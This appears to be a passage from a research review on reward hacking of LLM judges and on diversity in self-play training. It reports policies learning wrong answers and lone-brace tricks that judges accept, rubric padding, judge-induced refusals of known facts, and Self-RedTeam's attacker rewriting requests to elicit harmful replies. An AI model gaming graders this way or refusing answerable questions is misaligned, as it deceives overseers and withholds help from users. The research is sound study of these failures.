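*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern with a separate, frozen judge that was usually larger than the policy. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy had to add up 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It got every step right except the last, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82.

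Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. A 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57 per cent of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91 per cent, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100 per cent and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. Training the larger policy with an answer key improved its accuracy by about 5 points. But the smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with the key, so the judge may not be the only reason its accuracy failed to rise.

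### A panel of judges and a judge that solves the problem first

The wrong answers that Zhou's policy learned to write also fooled judges it had never trained against. A Llama judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57, and a Gemma judge's from 0.76 to 0.92. Even when Zhou required approval from both of these judges and the original Qwen judge, 55 per cent of the wrong answers passed.

Most of this result came from each judge being easy to fool separately, and correlation between the judges explains only the rest. If they had made independent errors at the same individual rates, they would have unanimously accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). According to Zhou, all three respond to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes wrong answers more plausible raises every judge's acceptance rate. No voting rule would prevent this if an extra approval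 can only help an answer.

When the panel was used as the reward, the policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, and the share of wrong answers they accepted unanimously rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The policy's accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

Making the Qwen judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's worked much better than adding judges. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Earlier, Zhou had only told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the solution if uncertain, and it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou concludes that the judge had been anchoring on the policy's answer.

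In the running example, a judge that reads a fluent solution ending in 50 km/h may find each step reasonable. If it commits to its own answer of 48 km/h before reading the solution, it will easily see the mismatch. It would accept 50 km/h only if it had made the same mistake. A judge that solves problems independently therefore has a false-positive rate no higher than its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge could solve 93 per cent of them, which gives a limit of 7 per cent. When told to recompute, the judge had a false-positive rate of 71.9 per cent, more than ten times this limit, so its calculation could not have been independent of the answer it was checking.

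Zhou also trained the policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, which prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problems itself, and a judge that can solve 93 per cent of them comes close to supplying an answer key. Zhou tested the method on programming problems by selecting the judge's favourite of 16 programs. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

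### Which mistakes training finds first

A policy can exploit a judge's mistake only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a trick's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If the policy writes 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2 per cent of them and that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time but that appears in only 0.5 per cent of answers is rewarded about once per step, so the policy should learn the less reliable trick first.

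Lyu and colleagues tested which of a judge's weaknesses a policy exploits first, using tricks such as answering with a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never wrote these on its own, so the researchers added the tricks to its fine-tuning data at different rates. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it started with the trick it had been exposed to most. In only six of them did it start with the trick the judge accepted most often. When the researchers blocked one trick with a fixed rule, exposure predicted which trick the policy exploited next in three of four runs. Because the researchers planted the tricks, the experiment doesn't show how often policies find such weaknesses unaided.

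A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of which judge would fail. One judge graded 97.9 per cent of ordinary answers correctly, and another graded 93.3 per cent correctly. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a single brace as the whole answer on 63 per cent of problems, but such answers were too rare in ordinary data to affect its accuracy.

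Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the way the algorithm calculates advantage helps explain why. For each of eight answers to a problem, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a trick earns the only reward in the group, its advantage is about 2.5. If six of the eight answers earn a reward, the advantage of each is about 0.5. A trick that works therefore changes the policy much more when the policy rarely solves the problem.

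A feature that a judge wrongly rewards can become common before the policy learns to exploit it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave answers a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner if the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, in which case ordinary training on the task would also make the feature more common. In the other two settings, the policy never exploited the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the feature.

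### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended tasks, developers often replace an overall score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical answer should name the likely cause (weight 5), give the dose and timing of a drug (3) and mention one warning sign (2). An answer that names the cause and a warning sign but gives the dose without the timing should earn 0.7. If the judge marks the drug criterion as met anyway, the answer earns 1.

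In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that three frontier models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same, which suggests that the two judges had similar weaknesses. The most common mistake was giving credit for partly met criteria.

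A judge can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare the policy trained with the strong judge against the original model on medical questions. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9 per cent to mistakes it should avoid, so adding material usually raised an answer's score.

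*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, gives another reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy alone. A judge that worked through a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate than they were on a standard test.

To detect reward hacking during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant gap between their scores may mean only that one judge is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. This method works only if the stronger judge catches errors that the training judge misses. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and gave answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. Both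 scores would then rise together, and comparing them would not reveal the reward hacking.

### How a few wrong verdicts can remove a whole category of answers

A judge that accepts wrong answers teaches the model to write convincing mistakes, and one that rejects correct answers can make the model stop giving answers it knows. Yue and Vance (2026) studied both errors in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs in which models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. A model therefore does best to answer only when it expects the judge to accept more than half the time.

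With an ordinary threshold, the judges accepted too many wrong answers and the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted an answer only if it put the probability that the answer was right above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. This judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers, so answering such a question earned about 0.08 on average, while abstaining earned 0.5. After training, Llama abstained on 98 per cent of held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had known before. It said "I don't know" when asked about the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but still named the capitals of present-day countries.

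To check whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance took a judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 5 per cent of the test questions about former-state capitals when they accepted all twelve answers, and 90 per cent when they rejected them all. Over the whole test, it abstained on only 6 to 8 per cent of questions in either case.

Verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on new questions. In one test, a grader accepted 35 per cent of wrong answers, chosen without any pattern. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones the grader accepted. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. A grader's correct knowledge carried over little better. Training with an answer key or a much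 stronger judge corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions.

A model can recognise a category in a new question, but it can't tell which individual answers the judge would have rewarded. It can also reuse a form of answer. When a grader favoured long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that learning to fool a judge carries over to new maths problems, since a model can attach a made-up remark from the judge to any solution.

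The trained models also showed larger differences between topics than their judges did. One judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day ones. The model trained on its verdicts refused 89 per cent of questions about former states but only 5 per cent of those about present-day ones.

This is a loss of variety, because one reply has replaced dozens of different correct ones. The loss shows up only across questions, not in repeated answers to the same question. Before training, Llama answered "Rome" 32 times out of 32 when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire, so a model that always says "I don't know" is no less varied on that question. When Yue and Vance prevented the trained model from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 94 per cent of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten most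 of the answers.

The problem also doesn't show up in average scores. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models trained on random rejections, where both groups abstained equally often. The two groups refused about the same number of questions they could have answered, 25.5 and 26.6 per hundred. But the strict judges' models concentrated their refusals in certain categories, which a developer would notice only by breaking the refusals down by subject.

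A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges mostly rejected the same right answers. The panel still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve capitals. The two models trained with this panel refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals they had known before training.

Yue and Vance also tested an alternative with no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and, if at least 20 agreed, used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This matched the real answer key to within 0.2 points out of 100 on average, and the models refused only 9 and 11 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals. But it didn't teach enough caution where a model was confidently wrong. It also rewards a model for repeating its most common answer, which is reasonable for a capital city but would narrow its output on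 a task with many good answers.

The experiment covers short factual answers from small models. Yue and Vance looked for the same effect in a task about when to refuse requests, but the result was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not concentrate in particular categories. It remains unclear whether a judge's dislike of certain subjects or styles would spread in the same way in essays or stories.

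### What makes graders' errors independent

Judges from different model families are somewhat more independent than judges from the same one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula Kohli uses, 21 judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes at a correlation of 0.53 and 2.7 at 0.34.

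Better voting rules cannot recover information that the judges lack. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to better judges. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11 per cent of the shortfall relative to independent voting. Repeated votes from a single judge add even less. In the test by Yang and colleagues, taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen judge's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

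Changing a judge's information or procedure can have a much larger effect. Zhou's judge improved, with no change of model, when it committed to an answer first. In Yue and Vance's experiment, every threshold at which the Qwen judge taught Llama to abstain also made Llama lose some of the former-state capitals. When the same judge could see the reference answer, Llama learned to abstain and kept them all. Mahmoud and colleagues reversed the preferences of three frontier models by removing the rubric.

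Extra information helps only if the judge uses it. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the judges that accepted a lone brace had been given the reference answer. A program comparing the brace with that answer would have rejected the brace every time. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a similar failure in a system that automatically rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to human ratings. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The judge stopped giving ratings, the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Wahi now lets simple mechanical checks overrule any LLM's approval.

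Judges that solve the problem separately can still make the same mistake, such as averaging the two speeds, so their independence depends on how differently they solve it.

Committing first is harder on open-ended tasks, because a judge that writes its own story and accepts only similar ones would reject many good alternatives. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to criteria or tests before reading the answer, but has not tried this. Such criteria would allow different answers, though they could still omit what matters, as the medical rubrics did.

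## Attacker-defender and proposer-solver self-play

A co-trained opponent might keep a policy's outputs varied by closing each weakness that the policy exploits. Researchers have measured this in two kinds of self-play. In attacker-defender training, where an attacker writes requests meant to make a defender respond badly, the requests stayed varied. But in proposer-solver training, where a proposer writes problems for a solver, the problems soon became repetitive.

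### Measures of variety

When outputs fall into categories, such as tactics or solution methods, variety depends on how evenly they fill them. If q(c) is the share of outputs in category c, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ q(c) log₂ q(c)

and the effective number of categories is 2^H. Shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent give an entropy of 1.5 bits and an effective count of 2.8, while three equal shares give exactly 3. The formula that d'Aliberti and colleagues used gives 2.7 for the uneven shares, because it puts less weight on rare categories.

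Embedding-based measures don't require predefined categories. The simplest is the average similarity between pairs of outputs, where a lower average means more variety. *The Vendi Score* (2022) converts the similarities into an effective count. It arranges them in an n × n matrix, divides by n and finds the eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and can therefore replace the category shares. The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that it runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.4.

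Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each output shares with the others. A high score means repetitive wording, but the metric can miss repeated ideas. For example, a problem about a car that drives out at 40 km/h and back at 60 may share few phrases with one about a cyclist who climbs a hill at 12 km/h and descends at 20, even though the same calculation solves both.

### One model as attacker and defender

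In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both attacker and defender, using a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, to make the defender more likely to handle it wrongly. The defender then replies. Both roles reason privately before they write. A separate classifier decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

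The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is harmful, and another depending on whether it refuses or answers appropriately. The attacker's reward is the negative of the total. If both amounts are 1, the defender's rewards are as follows.

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
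| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The game includes harmless requests because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless when it rewrites them.

For comparison, the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender. Near the end of training, they took about 250 attacks from each attacker, all written from the same set of starting requests. They then had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics.

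| | Fixed defender | Co-trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.90 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |

Attacks were also 17.8 per cent more varied by embedding distance when the defender was learning too. Liu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the co-trained defender learning to resist whatever has just worked, so the attacker gains less by repeating it. Against the fixed defender, one tactic kept working, and the attacker became worse at preserving the original request, which suggests that it won partly by changing the subject.

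Most of the difference seems to arise because the attacker trained against a fixed defender narrowed its range of attacks. In a test on a Llama model without its safety training, self-play made the attacks only 4.1 per cent more varied than those the model wrote before training. The gap was also smaller for harmless starting requests, where entropy was 2.29 bits (4.9 effective tactics) with self-play and 1.71 bits (3.3 effective tactics) with the fixed defender.

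A co-trained defender was also not enough by itself to keep attacks varied. When the researchers removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, even less varied than those of the attacker with the fixed defender. They credit only co-evolution for the wider range of tactics, but this result suggests that the attacker also needs private reasoning in which to plan.

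When one model played both roles, the Llama 3.1 8B attacker refused to write 25 per cent of its attacks, apparently because the safety training meant for the defender carried over. The Qwen attackers refused about 0.1 per cent or less.

The defender benefited from self-play. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 74 per cent of them before training, 51 per cent after training on a fixed set of requests and 37 per cent after self-play. But self-play also supplied 50 per cent more training examples, so more varied attacks may not explain the whole improvement.

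### What the equilibrium guarantees

A theorem in Self-RedTeam shows that, in an idealised version of the game, a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every request. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns zero or more, and a refusal always counts as safe. Suppose that some request still draws an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that request every time, so its equilibrium strategy must already keep the defender's reward at −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the players cannot be at equilibrium.

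"Safely" here means only that the classifier labels the reply harmless. If the classifier mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one, the attacker earns nothing for eliciting it, so the game rewards neither role for exposing the mistake. The trained models also scored as safer under several other graders, including benchmarks with their own labels, so the defender had not merely learned the quirks of one classifier. Those graders could still make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

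The theorem describes the end point but does not show that training reaches it. An automated attacker that plans over several turns still succeeded against the trained 14-billion-parameter model 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent before training.

The theorem doesn't guarantee varied attacks either. If the reward depends only on whether the defender's reply is safe, then every attack on a perfectly safe defender gets the same reward, and the attacker has no incentive to vary its tactics. Any pressure towards variety exists only while the defender still has weaknesses.

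### A proposer rewarded for uncertainty

In proposer-solver training, the opponent's success depends on how hard its problems are. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of the same model and no problems or answer key. They trained one copy to write maths problems and the other to solve them, in alternating phases. The solver answers each problem ten times. If p is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

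1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition, and never less than zero. A problem earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and nothing if all ten do. The aim is to find problems at the edge of the solver's ability, from which it should learn most. The solver then trains on problems where between three and seven answers agreed, using the most common answer as the key.

Suppose the proposer writes the average-speed problem, and the solver answers 50 km/h six times and 48 km/h four times. The proposer earns 0.8, and the solver then trains with 50 km/h as the right answer. The proposer would have earned the same if 48 km/h had won the vote, or if the problem had made no sense and the solver had been guessing. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that this reward reflects only how confused the solver is.

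The formula therefore lets a proposer keep reusing any template that confuses the solver. As the solver learns the template, its answers agree more often and the reward falls, but the proposer may be able to confuse it again by using larger numbers or adding a third leg to the journey, without coming up with a new kind of problem.

The repetition penalty does little to prevent this. It groups the problems in a batch by shared wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for each problem in the group. In a batch of 128, thirteen similarly worded problems would lose only 0.1 each. Rewording them would avoid most of that loss, and repeating problems from earlier batches isn't penalised. The penalty still has some value, since removing it lowered the solver's average on maths tests from 49.1 to 45.8.

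R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter solver's average score from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. GPT-4o judged that 79 per cent of the majority answers used as keys were right in the first round and 63 per cent in the third. Wrong keys can't fully explain the decline. In a separate check with a different grader, a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked when 71 per cent of its keys were right, while the larger model was still improving at 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of diversity, or the amplification of the model's own biases, may be a more fundamental cause.

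### Repetition that surface measures miss

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran the R-Zero loop for five rounds and measured the diversity of the proposer's problems in each. Nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, after which the Vendi score and the entropy of the proposer's outputs stayed about the same. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was flat throughout, so a developer who tracked only wording would have missed the change.

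By the last round, only 6.4 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter proposer's problems were of suitable difficulty, and most of the rest seem to have been too easy. The proposer had therefore not narrowed to problems that reliably earned its reward. The course of training may explain the collapse better than the reward-maximising policy does, as with the rare solutions that disappear during RLVR.

Vocabulary dropout blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch. Every token has a fixed probability of remaining available, except for a few that the output format requires, which are never blocked. The proposer can't use a blocked token, even if it would earn more reward. It can work around any particular set of blocked tokens, but it can't rely on the same phrases in every batch because the blocked tokens change.

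| Solver | Untrained | R-Zero | Dropout, 85% of tokens kept | Dropout, 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The scores are averages over six maths tests. Five rounds of ordinary R-Zero barely improved the 8-billion-parameter solver, while the stronger dropout raised its score to 43.8. The smaller model benefited only from the milder dropout, perhaps because it has fewer alternative ways to express the same problem. The size of the larger model's gain over R-Zero is uncertain, because more than four fifths of it comes from three sets of contest problems, and the R-Zero score on one of these had a standard error of 7.7 points.

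To test the problems separately from the training loop, Dineen and colleagues took the final problem sets from the larger models, kept the problems whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on problems from the dropout run averaged 41.3 across seven tests, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on problems from ordinary R-Zero. Better problems seem to explain at least part of the improvement.

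With the larger model, dropout also produced more problems with correct answers in the last round (325, compared with 163 without it). This could explain part of both the solver's gain and the rise in the Vendi score, because a larger set can contain more kinds of problem. But with the smaller model, the two sets of correct problems were about the same size (269 and 275), and the Vendi score was still 7.1 higher for the set from the dropout run. That is better evidence that dropout made the problems more varied.

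Dropout also increases variety without an opponent. A single model's entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 when it trained on grade-school maths with an answer key. With 5 per cent of the vocabulary blocked at random, the final entropy was 3.8 times as high. The extra variety in the proposer-solver loop therefore probably comes from the outside constraint, not from competition with the solver.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which R-Zero's problems can look more varied than they are. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares problems only within a batch, so a proposer can return to problems from an earlier round. It also compares wording, so a problem about a car and one about a cyclist count as different even if they require the same skill. During R-Zero training, the penalty fell while repetition rose within and across rounds. When GPT-4o compared new problems with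 their three closest predecessors, the share it judged to be duplicates grew from 71 to 84 per cent.

R-Diverse adds a memory of all earlier problems that passed the difficulty filter. To compare the skills that problems require, it uses a second model to translate each problem into a short program with neutral variable names, then embeds the program instead of the text. The car and cyclist problems both become a function that returns 2ab/(a + b), so their embeddings should be almost identical.

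The penalty for resembling earlier problems is

½ × max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, a − 0.25)

where m is the new problem's similarity to its closest predecessor and a is its average similarity to everything in memory. With m at 0.9 and a at 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. This is a large deduction, because the uncertainty reward in this version can't exceed 0.5. The first term discourages copying one earlier problem, and the second discourages staying in a region that the proposer has already covered.

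R-Diverse reduced the share of problems that repeated earlier ones only from 59 to 53 per cent, but its solver improved for longer than R-Zero's. With 4 billion parameters, it scored 52.6 after five rounds, while R-Zero's solver fell to 42.9, close to its starting score. Removing the memory component lowered R-Diverse's score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it to 50.5. Part of the memory's benefit comes from retraining the solver on old problems rather than from making new ones more varied, since removing only this replay lowered the score to 51.2.

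### When a game supplies the reward

The proposer can succeed with a meaningless problem because the only evidence of difficulty is that the solver's answers disagree with each other. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) explores rewards based on disagreement among several solvers, but these would help only as far as the solvers make different mistakes. The paper also cites research in which training a model on its agreement with itself led to confident errors that the model could not detect.

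In a game with fixed rules, the players' opinions don't affect who wins. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a model against itself at noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a trading game. According to *Stratagem* (2026), two instances of the current model play each other, the game engine gives each a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and training updates their shared weights. As Kenton and colleagues did, *SPIRAL* compared each result only with others in the same role, and also only within the same game. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning.

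The researchers also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while a model trained through self-play won between 50 and 53 per cent of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the model learned to exploit a static opponent, and the steady one as a sign that self-play kept challenging the model as it improved. Win rates alone can't establish this, because a rising rate might reflect real skill, and two players who had stopped learning could also each win about half their games.

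Scores on other tasks are stronger evidence. Self-play on the three games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5, although the games contained no test problems. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert game records raised the average only to 39.7, and training against fixed opponents also helped less than self-play. A Llama model that was already instruction-tuned gained only 2 points from self-play.

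The main experiments measured the model's skill, but not how varied its moves or answers were. The games also differ in whether they reward variety. Unlike noughts and crosses, poker does, because a player who never bluffs is easy to exploit.

### What separates the cases

Whether a successful move loses its value as the opponent learns, and whether something outside the players verifies success, help explain why some players keep making varied moves and others don't.

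| Player | Does a successful move lose its value? | What certifies success? | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a fixed defender | No | A classifier | 1.9 effective tactics |
| Attacker with a co-trained defender | Yes, when the defender learns to resist it | A classifier | 4.6 effective tactics |
| R-Zero proposer | Partly, but small changes may restore the solver's uncertainty | The solver's own votes | Narrowed by the second round |
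| SPIRAL player | Yes, when the opponent learns a counter | The game engine | Not measured |

With the fixed defender, the attacker narrowed even though a classifier graded every exchange, so outside certification is not enough. R-Zero shows that co-training is not enough either. Dineen and colleagues explain the difference between games and language in a similar way. A player who wants to create a hard position in a game usually has to find a strategically demanding one, whereas a proposer can write a question that produces disagreement without understanding why it is hard.

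This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied the two conditions separately in one set-up. The attacker and the proposer also start from different material, since Self-RedTeam drew on 26,000 prompts while R-Zero gives its proposer the same instruction every time. Varied prompts did not stop the attacker from narrowing against the fixed defender, but they may have helped the co-trained attacker stay varied.

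In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves coding tasks, and running the code checks the answers independently. This check does not in itself reward variety, because the model can give correct answers to repetitive tasks. It also doesn't guarantee a better solver. In the comparison by Li, He and colleagues, *Absolute Zero* scored 46.4 on maths with the 4-billion-parameter model, below R-Zero's peak of 49.1.

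Debate only partly meets the first condition. A generator can defeat a valid objection by correcting the flaw, but when the judge accepts a quibble about a correct solution, the generator has no flaw to correct. This may be one reason the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues converged on nitpicking even though their opponent was also learning.

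## Separate agents, past opponents and direct rewards for variety

A co-trained opponent gives a model an incentive to vary its outputs only while the opponent keeps learning to counter them. Developers can also try to increase variety by adding more agents, keeping old versions as opponents, or rewarding a model for answers that differ from its other answers.

### Several agents in conversation

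The simplest option is to let several models talk to each other without any training. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) put three copies of a model into a 1,000-round conversation with no topic, task or reward. They did this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The vocabulary kept growing, but the subject matter narrowed. As measured by a statistical model that groups words into topics, the effective number of topics per ten rounds fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

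On six questions from Reddit, human discussions also moved further from their starting point than the models' conversations. The average embedding distance was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for models over the same amount of text. Adjusting for the much larger number of participants in a Reddit thread reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.13.

Late in the conversations, a classifier could still identify which model had written a passage, so the agents had not simply become alike. A single model talking to itself also settled down in much the same way. Kong and colleagues suggest that models reinforce whatever has dominated the text so far. If so, extra agents would add little variety, because they all respond to the same history.

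Mixing model families did not help either. Conversations among GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 moved no further from their starting point than conversations among copies of the same model. The researchers also tried role prompts, with an explorer to open new directions, a critic, and a "branch keeper" to stop the others from merging their ideas. With these prompts, conversations stayed significantly closer to their starting point for two of the four models tested. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this, since it made the agents AI researchers and gave them a subject to discuss, while the standard conversation had no set subject.

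### Separate weights and separate data

In these conversations, the agents had no incentive to differ and no chance to learn different habits. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, gave each agent its own weights and training data. They used three copies of a model as generators and three more as critics. The agents "debate" a maths problem without a judge or a winner. Each generator writes an answer, then each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer. The critics' majority answer is treated as correct.

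Each generator trains only on its own answers that matched the majority. Each critic trains on its own exchanges that ended in the majority answer, including a fixed share in which the first answer was wrong, so it learns to correct mistakes. The retrained agents then produce the data for the next round.

For the car that drives out at 40 km/h and back at 60, one generator might assume a distance of 120 km and divide 240 km by five hours, while another uses the formula 2ab/(a + b). Both get an average speed of 48 km/h, and each trains on its own method. If one model trained on all the answers, the more common method could displace the other.

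On competition maths problems, a group of Phi-3 models improved from 58.8 per cent accuracy after one round of training to 66.0 per cent after five, and a Mistral group improved from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent. When Subramaniam and colleagues instead trained a single model on the pooled answers, its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell. After that first round, the Phi-3 group led the single model by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error, so the evidence for separate agents comes mainly from the later rounds.

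The researchers measured variety by how improbable one critic found another critic's answers, and this improbability rose over the rounds. They also measured the embedding distance between different agents' answers, which stayed about the same but fell sharply when all the agents were copies of the single trained model. The distance measure covers only answers that matched the majority, so it doesn't count disagreement over the final answer as variety. Both measures compare agents with one another, so each agent could still be very repetitive on its own, and a developer who released only one of them would lose the variety between them.

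Every agent trains towards the majority answer and none gains from another's mistake, so opposed incentives can't explain the result. A version whose agents merged solutions instead of criticising them also improved with training, though on the hardest problems the gain was only about one standard error. When copies of Llama 3 differed only in an identity given in the prompt, such as "GEN1" or "CRIT1", accuracy was 50.8 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for separately trained agents.

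The method takes much more compute than training one model, since a developer has to train six models and run them all to get an answer. As in R-Zero, the agents may also train on wrong majority answers.

### Pools of past opponents

A developer can also get several opponents by saving old ones. Game theorists use the term fictitious play for training against all earlier versions, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Fictitious self-play adapts this method to neural networks, which learn an approximate best response instead of calculating an exact one.

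Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, weights the pool more carefully. The developer plays every member against every other, calculates an equilibrium mixture of the members, trains a new member to beat that mixture, and adds it to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with rock, the first addition is paper. The equilibrium of those two is to play only paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is one third each.

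AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league with three kinds of member in 2019:

| League member | Opponents | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and the league's past members, especially those it loses to | Become strong against every strategy |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | Find weaknesses in the current main agents |
| League exploiter | The whole league | Find weaknesses that all members share |

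An exploiter that doesn't play well in general is still useful if it wins with a strategy that the main agents can't yet counter, because they then have to learn a response.

Language-model training has used simpler pools, such as the earlier provers' solutions on which Kirchner and colleagues trained each new verifier.

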